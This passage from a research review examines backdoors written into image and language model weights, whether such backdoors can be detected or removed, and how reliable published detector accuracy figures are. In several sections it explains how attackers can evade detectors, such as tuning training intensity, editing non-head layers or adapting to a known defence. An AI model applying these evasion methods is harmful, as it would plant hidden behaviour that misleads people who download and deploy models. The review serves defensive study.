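The theorem compares a backdoored model with a noised one, so it doesn't cover a defender who holds the original. A defender without the original could still benefit from a scanner that recognised the added noise, since honest publishers have little reason to add such noise. That scanner would have zero advantage in the game because it would flag both kinds of model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound backdoor detector must accept any model that behaves like a clean one, but a downloader can reject a file just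 because somebody has tampered with it.

Another difficulty is the size of real layers. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with

k √(ln d / t)

For the vision transformers with ten classes, d is 384, k is 19 and t is 10, which gives about 15. From the figures Choudhary and colleagues report, θ was at least 6,400. They consider this compatible with the theorem because the ratio of θ to k doesn't rise with width across their three networks. But that argument is about how θ might grow in ever wider networks, and it doesn't show that detection is hard in the networks they tested.

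A defender with the original weights could find the signal in those transformers with ordinary PCA. They would subtract the original weights from the released ones and compute the largest singular value of the difference. If the noise has standard deviation s, noise alone gives about (√384 + √10)s, or 23s. The signal gives about √6,400 × √10 × s, or 253s, which is 11 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues don't report this test.

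For some networks, measuring accuracy is enough to detect the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the noised ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both sets of accuracies are normally distributed, a detector that rejects every model below 85.5% would flag about 95% of the backdoored models and under 2% of the noised ones. Its advantage would be about 0.94, compared with a mean of 0.12 for the three published detectors. The game allows this test because the detector has access to the data. A real downloader would also need to know what accuracy to expect, perhaps from similar models.

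The test wouldn't work on the vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. (Choudhary and colleagues give the range for CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their detailed results are 0.2, 6.1 and 8.5.)

The attack they tested also differs from their proof in that it coordinates the changes to different classes, whereas the reduction produces independent changes. They argue that rearranging the changes leaves their joint distribution the same, but this is true only if the rearrangement doesn't depend on the changes.

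Finally, the edits are confined to fully connected layers, which in the ResNet-18 and the vision transformer means the classifier head. A defender with enough labelled images could train a new head from scratch, which would delete the implant without detecting it. The trigger might still work occasionally, as it sometimes does on unedited models. Replacing the head would probably fail against DF-LoGiT, which doesn't edit the head, because the new one is likely to learn a similar direction for "goldfish".

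### Does any of this protect DF-LoGiT?

A proof that one attack is undetectable does not extend to weight-level implants in general. DF-LoGiT has no such proof, and its edits include no random noise that could hide them. Shen and colleagues showed that it evades particular defences, which is a much weaker claim.

DF-LoGiT would probably be detectable in the formal game. The detector can be designed with full knowledge of the attack, so it could search the middle layers for exact duplicates or the last layer for a neuron that responds to a single number. If clean models never show these signs, such a detector would have an advantage close to 1. An attacker could change the design to remove the signs, but would then need a new argument that no others remain. The Sparse Backdoor proof wouldn't be enough, because it covers fully connected layers but not attention.

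In one formal sense, direct editing gives an attacker more power than poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who convey the trigger's rule to the model only through the labels of training examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker who writes the weights directly can install a rule that nobody could learn from examples, such as a signature check.

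Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result has limited use for a downloader, who has no labelled examples of triggered inputs. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. DF-LoGiT doesn't use the extra power of direct editing, because "any two of these three patterns" is a simple rule that a defender could learn from enough examples.

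In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical problem and prove that no detector can work universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. A successful detector must have some knowledge of the attack, even if only implicit. They stress that this doesn't rule out detection in specific settings. A search for duplicated weights is one such case, since it might expose DF-LoGiT but there is no reason to expect it to find an unrelated implant.

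### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can examine an input as well as the model may do better. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this setting as a game for binary classifiers. The attacker first chooses a clean function f. The referee then picks a trigger at random from the ordinary inputs, and the attacker produces a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

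Whether defence is possible depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

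The defence checks the suspect model's label for an input against its labels for other inputs. The defender uses the model to label a small random sample of inputs, learns a prediction rule from them and predicts the label of the input being checked. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the majority prediction. If it differs from the model's label, they reject the input. The samples have to be small so that they rarely include an input whose label the attacker changed.

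Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in 100,000. With samples of about 10,000 inputs, each prediction on a clean model is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the vote at most 2%. On a backdoored model, a sample has at most a 10% chance of including an altered input, and the voting corrects for most of these cases.

An edited vision transformer is far from meeting these conditions. DF-LoGiT's single-pattern version lowered DeiT-Small's accuracy by 0.47 points, so it changed the label of at least 0.47% of ordinary pictures. If the VC dimension is at least as large as the number of weights, 22 million, then VC × ε is above 100,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues also require the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who can choose it could easily make the backdoor undetectable. DF-LoGiT's attacker doesn't face that restriction.

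Limits on computing time make the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible whenever efficient learning is, and that defence can be faster than learning for small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks. An efficient defence could still exist for models produced by ordinary training.

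### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them, using an old idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never runs the program on x and y directly, so an error planted at that input does no harm.

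For a model whose correct outputs are nearly a linear function of the input, Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a line through the input. They run the model on both, extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to estimate the output at the original input, and take the median over many repetitions. Taken alone, each point looks like an ordinary random input, so it almost never activates the backdoor. The method needs no access to the weights, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the input.

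This differs from randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors shows that smoothing can neutralise triggers that change the input much less than the added noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around an input. Random points from the whole range of inputs fall outside that region.

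To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the basic linear method needs a model that is already accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of values in an input. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so the model's error on most pictures could be at most about a three-millionth of δ. Goldwasser and colleagues loosen this requirement under stronger assumptions about noise in the labels. They also give methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

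All these methods assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical form, so the defender has to know something about the task, though they don't have to trust the model. Whether a picture shows a goldfish is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has shown that image classification fits any of the other forms. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might eventually work on real models.

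## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

The theory does not rule out detectors that work on the models people actually train, so the evidence for any particular detector has to come from experiments. DFBScanner and HTell, which look for anomalies in the classifier head, have published detection rates of 97% and 99%. These rates apply to the collections of models used to test them, and a downloaded checkpoint may be quite different from those models.

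### What researchers test on

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They covered the papers on the subject from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two defences from elsewhere that other papers often use for comparison. They recorded by hand the datasets, networks, attacks and measures in each of the 183 papers.

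About 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class dataset that DeiT-S classifies. A typical paper used three datasets and between one and five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. DFBA and DF-LoGiT are both newer than the five most common attacks, the latest of which the review dates to 2021.

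About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to evade it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Leaving this attacker out is a serious gap for weight-level implants, because someone who edits weights directly can often avoid leaving a trace they know the defence looks for. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

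### The same defences on harder tasks

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacks poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data.

Defences that worked on small images often did not work on large ones. NAD, which repairs a finished model through further training, left convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with roughly 65% to 75% accuracy and an attack success rate of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, it severely reduced accuracy in every type of network.

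Only one defence, Metasift, did well on ImageNet-1K, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and an accuracy of 66% to 80%. But it selects clean examples from a training set before training starts, so a downloader can't use it. Metasift also did badly on CIFAR-100, where average accuracy was about 9% to 13% and the attack success rate reached 68% at the highest poisoning rate.

Some of these failures may be due to the defences' default settings, which Abad and colleagues used throughout. They acknowledge that this probably understated what several defences can do. A downloader would also have difficulty tuning a defence, though, because doing so properly requires backdoored models with known triggers.

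The experiments also show that a low attack success rate can mislead, because a repair method can lower the rate by ruining the model instead of removing the backdoor. I-BAU, another method for repairing finished models, had similar attack success rates on all three datasets, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced accuracy almost to zero. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes assigns only 0.1% of triggered pictures to the target class.

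Even repeating the same experiment can change the result. Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets attack ten times on a ResNet-18. Accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

Abad and colleagues ran a smaller test of the detectors Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, a newer method. The detectors generally caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which poison images without changing their labels. The paper describes ten poisoned models and mentions no clean ones, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. All five attacks in the paper's experiments are poisoning attacks, so the experiments don't test whether the detectors find implants written directly into the weights.

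### Failures on pre-trained models

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) examines detectors that need no clean images, using more than 30,000 models and a range of common backdoor attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind fail on most pre-trained models, and that serious weaknesses remained after they improved the methods.

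Zhao and colleagues propose a new signal, convergence speed (how quickly an optimisation settles on an answer), and report that a detector based on it outperforms existing methods. Many data-free detectors run a separate optimisation for each class, and a backdoor could plausibly make the one for the target class settle unusually fast. This is less clear for DF-LoGiT, whose two-of-three trigger provides little signal to guide the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues also describe unresolved ways for attacks to evade detection.

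Their finding seems to conflict only partly with the high rates for DFBScanner and HTell. In the DFBScanner experiments, Yu and colleagues also found that older data-free detectors did badly. MM-BD caught 38.7% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21.4% of clean ones, while DF-TND caught 22.4% and wrongly flagged 10.5%. The two groups therefore agree about much of the earlier work, which leaves the question of why the newer scanners did so much better.

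Calibration probably explains some of the difference. Yu and colleagues set DFBScanner's threshold separately for each combination of network and dataset, using models they had trained in the same way as the test models. HTell also needs settings that suit the network, including the kind of random numbers it feeds into the head. The table shows HTell's results when Yu and colleagues used the less suitable kind.

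| Network | Detection, suitable numbers | Detection, unsuitable numbers | False alarms, suitable | False alarms, unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| VGG16 | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 96.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| PreactResNet18 | 98.1% | 57.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

HTell's rule for choosing between them is wrong for the SqueezeNet design, which Yu and colleagues had to treat as an exception. They concede that detection remains difficult in open settings with many combinations of network and dataset.

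There is also evidence that DFBScanner can recognise poisoning attacks it wasn't calibrated on. When Yu and colleagues calibrated it on a random half of the attacks rather than all of them, its detection rate across all the attacks fell only from 90.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.2% to 96.8% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. This experiment didn't include unfamiliar network designs, and results varied between designs even with full calibration. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner caught every backdoored ResNet-18 but only 66% of the backdoored small six-layer convolutional networks.

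The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean models are tested. Yu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch with different random starting points, and suggest that this variety explains why BARBIE, an earlier detector, wrongly flagged 59% of them. Pre-trained models that other people have fine-tuned vary in further ways, so they could cause false alarms in a scanner that did well on models trained from scratch.

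Papers can also differ in what they count as a detection. The DFBScanner and HTell papers both test older detectors on 280 backdoored Tiny ImageNet models, with the same four network designs. For DF-TND, the two papers report identical false alarm rates and running times, but the detection rate is 26.8% in one and 0.7% in the other. For MM-BD, it is 34.3% in one and 20.0% in the other. This is probably because the HTell paper counts a detection only if the method also names the correct target class. Readers who compare rates across papers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in the quality of the detectors.

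### How intensely the attacker trains

An attacker can also lower a detection rate with an existing attack by changing how intensely the model trains on the poisoned data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only this intensity. They tested two trigger-reconstruction methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights.

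All three detectors had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. A 2024 preprint of the paper by Yan and colleagues reports tests on 140 models from TrojAI, the US government programme, half of which were backdoored. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

For the main experiments, they trained backdoors into a language model called RoBERTa-Base, which sorted film reviews by sentiment or identified hate speech. They used three levels of intensity:

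| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The two tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors made 18 combinations. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. The largest drop was on hate speech, where the weight-statistics classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even with moderate training, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models, although it had caught 81% of those in the TrojAI sentiment classifiers.

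Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger reconstruction in different ways. After conservative training, the slope of the loss still leads towards the trigger, but the loss there remains high, in one case about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search might therefore reach the trigger without identifying it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar ones, and the loss around the trigger is almost flat, so the search has little slope to follow.

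The weight-statistics classifier struggled because aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model than anything in the classifier's own training set. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities to that set, which might help until an attacker chooses a setting it doesn't cover.

The experiments that varied training intensity didn't test direct weight edits. An edited backdoor isn't trained in, but the attacker can still control how abruptly it switches on, and aggressive training changed that same property. The results therefore give a reason to expect trigger reconstruction to work poorly on some weight-level implants, though they don't measure how often it would fail.

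### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose that a detection rate does apply to the checkpoint in question. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor still depends on how common backdoors are. If π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

P(backdoored, given a flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

If 100 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, DFBScanner would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 94 of the 9,900 clean ones, based on its published detection rate of 97.17% and false positive rate of 0.95%. A flagged model would have a 51% chance of being backdoored. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, scanning a million models would produce about 97 correct alarms and 9,500 false ones, and a flagged model would have about a 1% chance of being backdoored.

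The false alarm rate has a large effect on these figures:

| Scanner and test set | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right, 1 in 100 backdoored | Same, 1 in 10,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, 210 clean models | 97.17% | 0.95% | 51% | 1.0% |
| DFBScanner, 382 clean models | 97.22% | 4.19% | 19% | 0.2% |
| HTell, 426 clean models | 99.03% | 2.11% | 32% | 0.5% |

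The first row is also uncertain because its 0.95% false-alarm rate is based on two false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.4%. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, the chance that an alarm is correct could be anywhere from about 22% to 89%.

Nobody knows how common backdoors are on public hubs, but tests of detectors usually include a far higher proportion of backdoored models than a hub is likely to have. When Yu and colleagues tested HTell on mixed collections of models, the lowest proportion was ten backdoored models to 100 clean ones. If one model in 10,000 on a hub had a backdoor, that would be about 900 times the hub's proportion.

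A scanner can still help decide which models to examine more closely. At the rates in the first row, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.9717 / 0.0095, or about 102. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, one alarm would raise the chance to about 1%, and a second alarm from an independent test with the same rates would raise it to about 51%. But two scanners that both examine the classifier head are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but harmless class could set off both. Comparing the model with a trusted copy would be a much better second test.

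When a scanner that reads only the head is used against DF-LoGiT, d equals a, and the formula gives π, the probability before the scan. Neither an alarm nor a clean result would therefore change that probability.

### What would a fair test require?

A test of weight-level implants would need a large number of clean models. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Neither scanner flagged any of the 64 clean models in the DFBA test, so the true rate for each could still be as high as 4.6%. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only when the false alarm rate is below about one in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low would take around 30,000 clean models with no false alarms.

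Edited models are much easier to produce. DF-LoGiT takes less than four milliseconds, so a researcher could make 1,000 backdoored copies of DeiT-Small, one for each target class, in a few seconds. Running a detector on all of them would show whether detection depends on the target class, which matters because some classes have natural triggers. But the copies would share almost all their weights, and a detector that failed on one might fail on all of them for the same reason. The test therefore also needs many different original checkpoints, preferably from different publishers.

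Researchers should run every defence on each checkpoint before and after they write the implant into its weights. Without the earlier result, they can't tell whether an alarm comes from the implant or from something already in the model. The clean models should include some that people have fine-tuned, merged or quantised for ordinary reasons, since many checkpoints on model hubs have been through one of these steps. Some of the models with implants should go through the same steps, to show whether routine changes hide the implant or disable it.

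Tests also need to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of editing the weights directly. Researchers could create four backdoors in each original checkpoint, one for each combination of method (edited or trained) and trigger (single-pattern or two-of-three). If a defence missed only the two-of-three backdoors, the trigger would be the likely cause. If it missed only the edited ones, the direct editing would be the more likely cause. Published tests of defences against DF-LoGiT include only one of these four backdoors.

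The defender should fix all thresholds before seeing the test implants, as Yu and colleagues did when they ran HTell on DFBA with HTell's existing settings. The calibration set should also omit some of the network designs used in the test, because a downloader may have a design that nobody has calibrated for.

In these tests, the attacker should know the defence and have time to adapt to it. A fast scanner helps attackers as well as defenders, since at the published speeds someone could make and check roughly 200 DF-LoGiT edits per second. Researchers would then need to report how much accuracy and attack success the attacker gave up to avoid detection, as Yu and colleagues did in their tests with a frozen head.
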